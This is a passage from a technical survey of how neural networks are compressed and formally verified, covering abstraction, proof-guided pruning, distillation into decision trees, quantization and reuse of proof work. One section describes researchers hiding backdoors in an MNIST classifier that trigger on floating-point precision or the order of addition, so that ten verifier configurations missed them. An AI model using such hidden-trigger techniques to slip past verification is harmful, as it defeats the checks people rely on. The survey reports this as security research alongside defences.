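The time limits and perturbation sizes differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Verifiers have also improved so much since then that ACAS Xu is no longer a hard benchmark. All the experiments used Marabou, and those for NARv also used Planet. Liu and colleagues say they did not test their method with verifiers based on bound propagation. The table therefore does not show whether merging would speed up a current tool such as α,β-CROWN.

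### Covering the original from both sides

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, avoid labels by letting the abstraction output a range instead of a single number. Their method bounds each neuron's output over the region and looks for groups of neurons whose outputs all stay close to a common value. It removes each group, multiplies the neurons' ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's biases, which become intervals.

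In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so removing it gives ReLU(x) + [0, 0.5]. The upper end is the network that Freeze produced. The lower end bounds the original from below, so the abstraction can also prove that an output never falls below some limit.

The method works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. For a given image, many sigmoid neurons output values very close to 0 or 1, which makes them easy to group. Neurons that represent neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values. Ladner and Althoff report that their method reduces networks to a fraction of their original size and cuts verification time to a similar degree.

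*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstract networks to find a set of input features that provably fixes the predicted class, even when the other features vary within a given range. When it refines an abstraction, it merges only neurons that were already merged in the coarser version, so the refined network's output range lies inside the coarser network's.

### Proving that the abstraction is correct

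Elboher and colleagues (2025) describe how to give an independent checker proofs that the small network has the property and that it over-approximates the original.

The first part uses a version of Marabou that records its case splits as a proof. Marabou works with ordinary biases, so the interval biases need translating, for example by adding an input for each interval. In the two-neuron example, the network becomes ReLU(x) + p, where p is a new input between 0 and 0.5.

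For the second part, the checker receives both networks and compares them layer by layer. It confirms that the remaining weights match the original's and that each interval bias accounts for the removed neurons. In the example, it would check that the removed neuron outputs between 0 and 0.1, that multiplying this range by five gives 0 to 0.5, and that the other neuron is unchanged. These checks are simple enough to do in exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors. The checker does not have to work out which neurons to merge.

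Recording a proof takes extra time and memory, so the method first runs the loop with any fast verifier. It produces the two proofs only after the verifier has settled the property on some abstraction, and refines further if either proof fails. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give much smaller proofs, but their 2025 paper describes work in progress and includes no implementation or measurements.

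*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks the proof instead of the network, by deleting intermediate results that the final argument does not depend on. Its best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. It also added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

### Pruning that a proof justifies

Some neurons can be removed without any loss of precision. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, look for ReLUs that are provably stable throughout the input region. An always-inactive ReLU can be deleted without changing the network's output there, and the weights of an always-active one can be folded into the next layer.

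In the two-neuron example, pruning the second neuron led to a false conclusion about the original for x between 0 and 1. But that neuron is inactive for x between 0 and 0.9, so the pruned network ReLU(x) equals the original there. Between 0.9 and 1, both neurons are active, and the network reduces to 6x − 4.5. The maximum is 0.9 on the first part and 1.5 on the second, so the output stays below the limit of 1.6. Because each reduced network equals the original on its own part of the region, any counterexample found there would also be a counterexample for the original.

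Lahav and Katz find such neurons in three stages. They first compute bounds with an optimisation solver, allowing it ten seconds for each bound. They then run 100,000 random inputs through the network to rule out neurons that change state. Finally, they use Marabou to check the few candidates that remain. The random inputs can only show that a neuron must stay. Unlike ordinary pruning based on activity, this method always requires a proof before removing a neuron.

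How many neurons Lahav and Katz can remove depends heavily on the size of the input region. Over the whole input range of the ACAS Xu networks, only 4.2% of neurons are fixed in a single state. When they divided the input range into 32,768 boxes, they could establish from the solver's bounds alone that an average of 67.3% of neurons were fixed within each box. On a random sample of 50 boxes, the full procedure removed 82.5% of neurons. About 12 percentage points of that came from neurons whose removal changes the scores but provably never changes the chosen class.

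Splitting the input range into boxes works for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image network would need far too many boxes. Local robustness questions already concern small regions, though, so many neurons may be fixed without further splitting. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a preprocessing step that finds the fixed neurons by bound propagation, removes them, and passes the smaller network to an existing verifier. This sped up several tools, including α,β-CROWN, which is evidence that exact removal helps a modern verifier.

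Lahav and Katz also remove neurons that are almost fixed, by replacing the ReLU with the straight line that has the smallest maximum error. If the neuron's input ranges from −a to b, that error is ab/(2(a + b)). For the second neuron in the example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, which gives an error of 0.045, or 0.225 after multiplying by the outgoing weight of 5. The network becomes 1.5x − 0.225, and its output never differs from the original's by more than 0.225.

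On ACAS Xu, allowing an error of 0.01 per neuron raised the share of removed neurons only from 4.2% to 4.9%, while the bound on the network's output error rose to 525. Allowing an error of 0.0001 per neuron kept that bound at 0.02, but hardly any additional neurons could be removed. Lahav and Katz say that their output bounds are far from tight, so the true errors may be much smaller.

### What an abstraction costs

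An abstraction usually works for only one property. The inc and dec labels depend on which output the property concerns, so a property of another output needs new labels and new merges. Freeze and the interval method also depend on the input region, so verifying robustness around a hundred images can mean building a hundred abstractions, although Ladner and Althoff describe some cases in which a reduced network can be reused. Merging without freezing gives a guarantee for all non-negative inputs, so one merged network can serve several regions as long as the output in question stays the same.

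Building the abstraction is usually quick. Elboher and colleagues found that choosing which neurons to merge took negligible time compared with verification. The larger risk is that the abstraction is too coarse, so the verifier runs for many rounds on ever larger networks and still has to verify the original in the end. Nobody can tell in advance how many rounds a question will need. For easy questions, even a single round may take longer than verifying the original directly, as in the MNIST experiment with the smallest perturbation. Liu and colleagues suggest trying a bounding method on the original first and using abstraction for the questions it leaves open.

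## Compressing first and verifying the network that will be deployed

When a compressed network f′ replaces the original f, a proof about f′ is enough, because the verifier checks the compressed network itself. In the two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) exceeds its limit of 1.2, but someone who deploys the pruned network, ReLU(x), in its place has the guarantee they need.

The proof still covers only the stated property. The steep rise above 0.9, which the pruned network has lost, may have had a purpose, such as triggering an alarm. A proof that the output stays below 1.2 would not reveal this loss. The team therefore has to check separately that the compressed network still performs its task, usually by measuring its accuracy on test data.

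### From training to proof

Guidotti and colleagues built a pipeline for this purpose in 2020. For neuron pruning, it has five steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that makes some neurons nearly irrelevant.
2. Remove those neurons.
3. Fine-tune the network, which means training it a little more to recover lost accuracy.
4. Fold the batch normalization layers into the layers before them.
5. Run the verifier on the result.

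Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable. If z is a neuron's weighted sum, the layer computes γ(z − μ)/s + β, where μ and s are the typical centre and spread of z during training, and γ and β are learned. The penalty in step 1 pushes the γ values towards zero. A neuron with γ near zero has almost the same output for every input, so step 2 removes the neurons with the smallest γ. For weight pruning, Guidotti and colleagues train the network normally, set the smallest weights to zero, and fine-tune.

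Step 4 is needed because some verifiers do not accept batch normalization layers. Once training ends, γ, μ, s and β are constants, so the layer is linear and can merge with the linear layer before it. A weight w becomes γw/s, and a bias b becomes γ(b − μ)/s + β. If w = 4, b = 0, γ = 1, s = 2, μ = 2 and β = 3, the folded neuron has a weight of 2 and a bias of 2. For an input of 5, the original pair of layers computes (20 − 2)/2 + 3 = 12, and the folded layer computes 2 × 5 + 2 = 12.

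Unlike pruning, folding leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic. But it changes the stored numbers, and therefore the rounding, so it is safest to deploy the folded version that the verifier checked.

### An early test with three verifiers

Guidotti and colleagues tried the pipeline on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For each dataset, they trained one network with 112 hidden neurons and another with 224, and pruned each network at three strengths. They then ran three verifiers on the resulting networks: Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN, which combines over-approximation with an exact solver. For each query, the verifier had 600 seconds to determine whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 could change the predicted class.

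The table gives the results for the smaller MNIST network. "Measured robustness" is the share of images that survived a standard attack.

| Version of the network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Measured robustness | ERAN, of 20 | MIPVerify, of 20 | Marabou, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 0.982 | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of neurons removed | 83 | 40,482 | 0.982 | 0.264 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
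| Half of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 0.975 | 0.204 | 17 | 15 | 5 |
| Three quarters of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 0.951 | 0.170 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 0.982 | 0.346 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Strong penalty, nothing removed | 112 | 52,896 | 0.961 | 0.200 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Before pruning, none of the verifiers settled any queries. After pruning removed about three quarters of the hidden neurons, ERAN settled all 20. Pruning also lowered accuracy by three points and measured robustness by nearly half. A verifier can settle a query either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample, so although pruning made the network easier to verify, it probably also increased the share of queries that ended in a counterexample.

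The last row of the table shows that the penalty alone produced much of the effect. With the strongest penalty and no neurons removed, ERAN also settled all 20 queries, and measured robustness had already fallen to 0.200. Guidotti and colleagues think that ERAN and MIPVerify discard a neuron if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero. If so, the penalty had in effect already pruned the network. The larger MNIST network fits this explanation, since its penalised and pruned versions have the same accuracy (0.963) and the same measured robustness (0.151).

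On the larger networks, only aggressive pruning helped. ERAN settled 19 of 20 MNIST queries after pruning removed 80% of the hidden neurons, but only one after it removed half. On Fashion-MNIST, ERAN settled 20 queries at 80% pruning and none at 50%.

Guidotti and colleagues picked images on which the attack succeeded against every version of a network or against none. This makes the verifiers' results easier to compare, but it limits what this experiment can show about robustness because it leaves out the images on which pruning changed the outcome of the attack.

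They also could not explain why neuron pruning lowered measured robustness on MNIST while weight pruning raised it. They mention earlier work that linked a loss of robustness to pruning networks more than fiftyfold, but they shrank their own networks at most tenfold. More plausibly, they also suggest that fine-tuning is meant to recover accuracy and does not reward robustness. Training against attacks during fine-tuning might therefore help.

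The original networks are small by current standards. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled most of its competition questions about image classifiers that had more than ten times as many parameters. So the 2020 results are better evidence about which kind of pruning helps than about how small a network must be for verification to succeed.

### Why removing neurons helped more than removing weights

MIPVerify translates a network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the translation. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

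y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the constraints force y = z, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, they force y = 0, so it is inactive. Stable neurons don't need this variable.

Removing an unstable neuron removes its variable a and the associated constraints, whereas setting a weight to zero removes only one term from one sum. Guidotti and colleagues confirmed the difference in the logs of Gurobi, the solver that MIPVerify uses, where the programs for neuron-pruned networks had less than a quarter as many integer variables as those for weight-pruned networks.

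Weight pruning helps a verifier more if it does not split cases. ERAN's incomplete mode only computes bounds, and most of that work is arithmetic on the weights. For the smaller MNIST network, this mode took 2.12 seconds per query on the original, 0.40 seconds with three quarters of the neurons removed, and 0.23 seconds with 90% of the weights removed.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

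In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) chose a training method that would make the network faster to verify. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. They then added an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights towards zero. Finally, they pruned small weights and some of the ReLUs. The table shows the effect of adding each step for MNIST networks when each pixel can change by up to 0.1.

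| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With small weights pruned as well | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| With ReLUs pruned as well | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the network in the first row and 120 seconds per image for the others. The 19% is also based on only the first 100 test images, because checking all 10,000 would have taken too long. The difference is still far too large to be due to the small sample.

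The rise from 19% to 89% mostly reflects faster verification. An image counts as proved only if the verifier finishes in time. Verification of the first network averaged nearly 50 minutes per image under a one-hour limit, so most of its unproved images probably timed out. The network may have been robust on many of them.

Making the weights sparse helped much more here than in the experiments of Guidotti and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer variables in the verifier's constraints. The ℓ1 penalty may also have helped by shrinking weights throughout training, which tends to narrow the range of values each neuron can receive, so more neurons become stable. Deleting only the smallest weights after normal training would narrow those ranges less.

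Xiao and colleagues also target stability directly. During training, they calculate interval bounds l and u for each neuron's input and add the penalty −tanh(1 + l·u). If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and l·u is positive, so the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If the bounds lie well on either side of zero, l·u is strongly negative and the penalty approaches +1. Adding this penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times as fast.

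A large network can be easier to verify than a smaller one if fewer of its ReLUs are unstable. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 ReLUs, only 100 of them unstable, which will probably be easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. A team that can retrain its network may be able to make it verifiable without removing many neurons.

### Keeping the same answers on a validation set

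Some teams have a trained network that they would rather adjust than retrain. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, describe a method that rewrites such a network one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program looks for weights and biases with the smallest total absolute value, which sets many of them to zero. The new values must satisfy three conditions on every image in a validation set:

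- The layer's outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of their original values.
- Every ReLU from that layer onwards stays active or inactive as before.
- The network still chooses the correct class, if necessary by a required margin.

The conditions behind the "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's subtitle apply only to the validation images, of which the MNIST experiments used 200. The method does not bound how far the old and new networks can differ on any other image.

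The new networks are much easier to verify. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.03, ERAN proved robustness for 22.5% of test images before the rewrite and 75.5% after it. For eight layers of 200 neurons and changes of up to 0.01, the share rose from 22.5% to 80%. Producing the new network took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes.

Pruning by weight size alone did not have this effect. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine published versions of an MNIST network, from which other researchers had removed between 10% and 90% of the weights. All nine kept high accuracy, but none was easier to verify than the original.

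The same study shows that the new network's robustness proofs do not always hold for the old one. Marabou checked the smallest network before and after the rewrite on 1,800 questions, pairing each of 200 test images with nine wrong classes. It proved the new network robust in 1,237 cases. In those cases, it found the original robust in 41 and not robust in 269, and timed out in the remaining 927. At least one in five of the new network's proofs would therefore be false for the original. For the 6-bit quantized classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues, the corresponding error rate was about one in twenty.

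For a team that deploys the new network, those 269 cases are an improvement because the rewrite removed real weaknesses. Marabou found no case in which the original was robust and the new network was not, although it timed out on some queries.

The rewrite can also reduce accuracy. Baninajjar and colleagues applied it to 23 networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, each trained for one patient. The verifiers proved robustness for up to 24 times as many samples, but average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. For 14 networks that detect irregular heartbeats, accuracy stayed about the same, at 92.0% compared with 91.5%. If a rewritten seizure detector misses more seizures, it may be the worse choice even if its robustness can be proved for many more samples.

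Pruning can also speed up the search for counterexamples to the original network. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) reports that using a pruned network to find them was faster in most cases than searching the original directly, even without fine-tuning. Where the direct search sometimes timed out, light pruning reduced the number of timeouts.

### Replacing a network with a decision tree

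A team can also verify a distilled student and deploy it in the teacher's place. The student can be a different kind of model from the teacher. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distil neural networks that play games or control machines into decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point. Each path through the tree corresponds to a set of linear inequalities, which existing solvers handle well.

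Their algorithm, VIPER, first records the states that the teacher encounters and the actions it takes, then trains a tree on these examples and runs it. The tree's mistakes may lead it into states that the teacher never reached, so VIPER labels those states with the actions the teacher would take, adds them to the data, and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the tree that performs best. During training, it gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most future reward.

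This weighting keeps the trees small. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still not the best available compromise between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues gave their fullest proof for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play. The teacher network scored perfectly over 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. They then used a solver to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies after each return.

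The solver found a counterexample instead. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a clearly poor action in one group of states and added a node to the tree that chose a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle slightly also solved the problem. After each change, the solver proved that the controller never loses. Every run took less than five seconds.

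The original network did not have this flaw, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. The final proof covers the repaired tree. In the other version of the fix, it also depends on the longer paddle.

A tree may also use different inputs than its teacher does. In Atari Pong, the teacher worked from images, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the positions of the ball and paddle. Proofs about the tree assume that these numbers are correct and do not cover the software that extracts them from the screen.

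Distillation can also copy a teacher's faults. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a controller balancing a pole on a cart was stable, meaning that the system settles at its target. The score only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so the teacher network and the tree distilled from it both scored perfectly without being stable. They then used a conventional controller as the teacher and obtained a three-node tree, which they proved stable near the target using an approximation of the cart's physics.

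### Changes after verification

Quantizing a network after verifying it leaves the deployed version without a proof, and accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness is lost. In an experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues, 7 bits were enough for accuracy above 90%, but robustness above 90% required 9 bits.

The safest order is to quantize first and verify the integer version, but this can take much longer. Giacobbe and colleagues' verifier took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, it proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but timed out on every image at 7 bits or more. An alternative is to verify the unquantized network and prove a bound on the quantization error.

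Even with fixed weights, a network's output can depend on the computer that runs it, because in floating-point arithmetic the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. At standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some change the order from one run to the next.

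Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide backdoors in an MNIST classifier. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above and activate harmful behaviour if the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. The network was 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. With one version, processing images one at a time instead of in groups of ten was enough to change the network's behaviour, even on the same graphics processor and with the same software.

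They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including three of β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. All ten missed a backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition. The verifiers bounded the network's output in exact arithmetic, where the harmful behaviour never appears.

These networks were sabotaged, and the hardest backdoor never activated in any of the environments Szász and colleagues tried. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it probably matters only where the margin is also tiny. The result is more worrying for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source, because a proof about the exact-arithmetic version cannot rule out such a backdoor.

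Interval bounds cover the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding, and these never vary. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Integers can also be added in any order without changing the result, as long as no number grows too large for its format.

### Numerical faults on sparse networks

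Pruning can also cause a verifier to malfunction. In some tests by Guidotti and colleagues, MIPVerify returned "not a number" instead of an answer, a failure that is at least easy to notice. Its developers confirmed that the sparse weight matrices caused numerical problems in Gurobi.

Marabou's fault was more dangerous. On some queries, it stopped immediately and reported "unsatisfiable", the usual answer for a proved property. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability and counted these results as timeouts. They had reason for suspicion because an attack had already found counterexamples for the images in about half of Marabou's queries. A user without those counterexamples could have mistaken the reports for very fast proofs.

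Anyone verifying a heavily pruned network can guard against this by including some queries with known counterexamples. If the verifier reports one of those as proved, its other proofs are suspect. It may also help to remove any neurons left without connections before running the verifier, and to check the results with a verifier that uses a different method.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation guidance already distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the network that runs in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists "trained model implementation" and "inference model verification" as separate steps after verification of the learning process. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, arranges the same steps in a W-shaped cycle in which engineers verify the trained model, implement it, and then verify the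 inference model as they integrate it into the larger system.

A proof about the trained network does not complete verification if engineers then prune, quantize or convert the network. The resulting inference model needs its own verification, and a proof about the final compressed network would provide evidence for that.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It opened them for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and it calls for assurance throughout a system's life. If an update changes the weights, the network needs a new proof, although Li and Li's MUC-G4 can speed up that proof by reusing work from the old one.

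## Reusing the original's proof work on the compressed network

Verifying the compressed network f′ from scratch discards everything the verifier worked out about the original. Much of that work may still be useful, since the two networks usually behave alike on most inputs. Researchers call reusing it "proof transfer". A sound method copies individual steps of the old proof and rechecks each one with the weights of f′. Despite the name, copying the original's verdict to f′ is invalid.

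Proof steps reused from the original network need to be rechecked on the compressed one, because even fine-tuning can invalidate an earlier safety proof, as Cheng and Yan point out in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*. Reuse still saves time, because checking a step is often much faster than finding it. If a step fails the check, the verifier loses some time but does not produce a false proof.

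Reuse also requires that a verifier has already run on the original. A team that compressed its network because no verifier could handle the original has little to reuse.

### Saving regions from a middle layer

To show that no change to any 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image alters its class, a verifier must answer 729 queries, one for each position of the patch. By the middle layers, the ranges of values for these queries overlap heavily. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses this overlap to speed up repeated queries on a single network. It stores templates, which are regions of middle-layer values for which the verifier has already proved the robustness property. If all the values for a new query fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

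Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, extended templates to compressed networks. Their tool, FANC, works in four steps:

1. On the original network, find a large change to part of the image that the verifier can prove harmless. Store the resulting range of each neuron at the chosen layer as a template.
2. Run the unchanged image through f′ up to that layer, and widen the template to include a small neighbourhood of the result.
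3. Push the widened template through the remaining layers of f′. Discard it if the property no longer follows.
4. For each query, compute bounds on f′ up to the chosen layer. If they lie inside a surviving template, the property holds. Otherwise, continue to the output as usual.

Suppose the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) must never exceed 1.6 for x between 0 and 1, and a template allows outputs from 0 to 1 for the first hidden neuron and from 0 to 0.12 for the second. The network's output within the template is at most 1 + 5 × 0.12 = 1.6, so the template is valid for f. If compression changes the weight of 5 to 4.8, this maximum falls to 1.576 and the template stays valid. The second neuron's actual output is at most 0.1, so every input from 0 to 1 produces hidden outputs inside the template, which completes the proof.

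If the weight becomes 5.2 instead, the template allows 1.624, so FANC must discard the template. The property still holds because the compressed network's real maximum is 1.52, but the verifier has to prove it without the template. This fallback lets FANC prove everything the underlying verifier would prove on its own.

Widening the old template helps when compression has moved a query's values just outside it. The widened region is only a guess at what will be useful, so widening comes before the check in step 3. In the experiments, widening raised the average speedup from 1.26x to 1.5x.

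Ugare and colleagues tested FANC with DeepZ, a verifier that computes bounds without splitting cases. They used four robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. On versions quantized to 16 or 8 bits, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ alone, with a median of 1.55. Between 28% and 85% of the templates passed the recheck, and between 41% and 99% of queries matched one of those templates. These speedups exclude the time needed to create the templates. With that time included, the speedup for verifying the original and one quantized copy ranged from 0.99 to 2.35.

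The quantized networks had rounded weights but still used floating-point arithmetic, so these proofs do not cover a chip that runs the network in integer arithmetic.

The FANC pruning experiments removed between 10% and 90% of the weights in the fully connected layers and checked robustness to changed patches. The median speedup was 1.48, but on one MNIST network the gain disappeared abruptly. On that network, FANC was 2.78 times as fast as DeepZ with 60% of the weights removed, 1.09 times as fast with 70%, and slightly slower with 80%. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, FANC was still slightly faster with 90% removed.

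Ugare and colleagues suggest predicting such a drop by measuring how far the two networks' layer outputs differ on sample inputs, relative to the size of those outputs. For the MNIST network, the largest difference rose from 0.1 to 0.16 as the speedup disappeared. Another network still ran 1.36 times as fast at 0.27, so no single threshold works for every network, and the measurement only helps someone decide whether reuse is worth trying.

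Templates do not speed up the most common robustness question, in which every pixel may change slightly. That question usually takes one query per image, while creating a template typically takes five to ten runs of the verifier.

### Starting from the old search tree

A verifier that uses branch and bound produces a tree of cases. The proof is complete when the bounds settle every leaf, meaning every case the verifier did not split further. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse this tree in a tool called IVAN.

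In one example, verifying a network with four ReLUs takes four splits. These produce a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves, and the verifier computes bounds at all nine. For a copy of the network with slightly different weights, the verifier can start at the five leaves. Here the bounds settle all five without another split, so the verifier does five bound calculations instead of nine.

The old tree may also contain splits that did little to improve the bounds on the original network. IVAN scores each split by this improvement and removes the poor ones, keeping one of the two subtrees below each. In the example, the resulting tree has three leaves, so three calculations are enough. IVAN also uses the scores to choose new splits if any leaf remains unsettled.

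Starting from the leaves is sound because every neuron must be either active or inactive, whatever the weights are. The leaves therefore still cover every input, and IVAN computes new bounds for each leaf on f′. If the underlying verifier is complete, IVAN is complete too, since it can keep splitting.

Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree will work without further splits if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. Suppose the property limits a single output, the old proof had a margin of 0.5, and the vector of values entering the last layer has length at most 10. Then the tree still works if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is at most 0.5/10 = 0.05. Compression normally changes every layer, and the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

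The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same verifier without reuse. The first two columns of results are for quantized networks. The other three are for networks with each weight randomly changed by the given percentage.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
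| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Reuse helps less as the weights move further from those of the original network. At a 10% change, reuse slowed verification for four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited them. On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast at 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast at 8 bits.

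Most of the saving comes from hard queries. One MNIST query took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, which had cut the old tree from 345 nodes to 28. On the same network, 83 easier queries gained little or nothing, but together they took only 16 seconds.

IVAN requires f′ to have the same architecture as f. Quantization preserves the architecture, and so does weight pruning if the zeroed weights stay in place, although the experiments did not include pruning. If pruning deletes neurons, some of the old splits refer to neurons that no longer exist.

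### Rechecking contradictions

MUC-G4 can handle these structural changes because it saves smaller pieces of the proof. A verifier rules out a counterexample in one case by showing that the case's assumptions contradict each other. These assumptions include the input region, the network's weights, the violated property and the states of some neurons. Often the contradiction needs only a few of the neuron states. MUC-G4 removes the others until it reaches a minimal unsat core, a set of contradictory constraints that would stop being contradictory if any one were removed.

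Li and Li illustrate this with a small network. One path through its search tree fixes the states of three neurons, with the first two inactive, and ends in a contradiction. MUC-G4 drops the third neuron's state and then the second's, and the contradiction remains each time. The first neuron being inactive is therefore enough to rule out a counterexample, whatever the states of the other two. This eliminates four of the eight possible combinations of states.

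In the two-neuron network, the state of a single neuron can be enough to rule out a counterexample. Suppose the output limit is 1.2. When the second neuron is inactive, the output never exceeds 1, so no counterexample is possible, whether or not the first neuron is active. The counterexample at x = 1 occurs when the second neuron is active.

Suppose someone prunes the second neuron's connection to the output. MUC-G4 first returns to the case that contained the old counterexample. The output there is now x, which never exceeds 1, so this case no longer contains a counterexample. MUC-G4 then rechecks the saved contradiction for the inactive case, and it still holds. The two checks together prove the property for f′. The saved contradiction was useful even though the property failed on the original network.

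MUC-G4 rechecks each saved contradiction because it depends on the network's weights. If a contradiction no longer holds, MUC-G4 searches the cases it used to rule out. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) skips the recheck because it keeps the network fixed and only narrows the query, for example by shrinking the input region, so any contradiction found in the wider query still holds. This method made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast, but it does not apply once compression has changed the weights.

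Li and Li tested MUC-G4 on quantized versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using two properties. Every saved contradiction still held in 17.4% of cases, at least 95% held in another 76.8%, and at least 90% held in the rest. Verification was 14.1 times as fast on average, and MUC-G4 also settled about a third of the queries that had previously timed out.

Pruning disrupted the old proofs much more. The test used eight small MNIST networks, the largest with 200 hidden neurons, with 20% of their connections pruned. At least 80% of the contradictions survived in 47.2% of cases, but fewer than 20% survived in 16.7% of cases. The average speedup was 9.2x, although three queries took much longer with reuse.

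These averages do not show that MUC-G4 is faster than IVAN. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a basic solver they wrote themselves, to keep other verifiers' search strategies from affecting the result. They acknowledge that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. None of the experiments with FANC, IVAN or MUC-G4 used α,β-CROWN, so they do not show how much time reuse would save with the best current verifier.

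### Why templates sometimes fail to match

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) examined when templates save time. They ran many queries on each network without compressing it, so their results don't cover the added difficulty of adapting templates to new weights.

Their cost model assumes that every layer takes equally long to analyse. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer that holds the template, and ρ the share of queries that match. Let h be the time spent creating and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. The speedup is then

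S = 1 / (1 + h − ρ(L − k)/L).

In a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3 and 5% overhead, a match rate of 80% speeds up verification by a factor of about 1.7. At a match rate of 5%, verification is about 2% slower than without templates. Templates save time only when the match rate exceeds about 9%. Moving the template to layer 6 raises this threshold to 35%, because a match there saves only one layer of work.

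Later layers tend to produce more matches, so the choice of layer is a compromise. Match rates were also generally higher for networks trained to be provably robust than for networks with standard or adversarial training.

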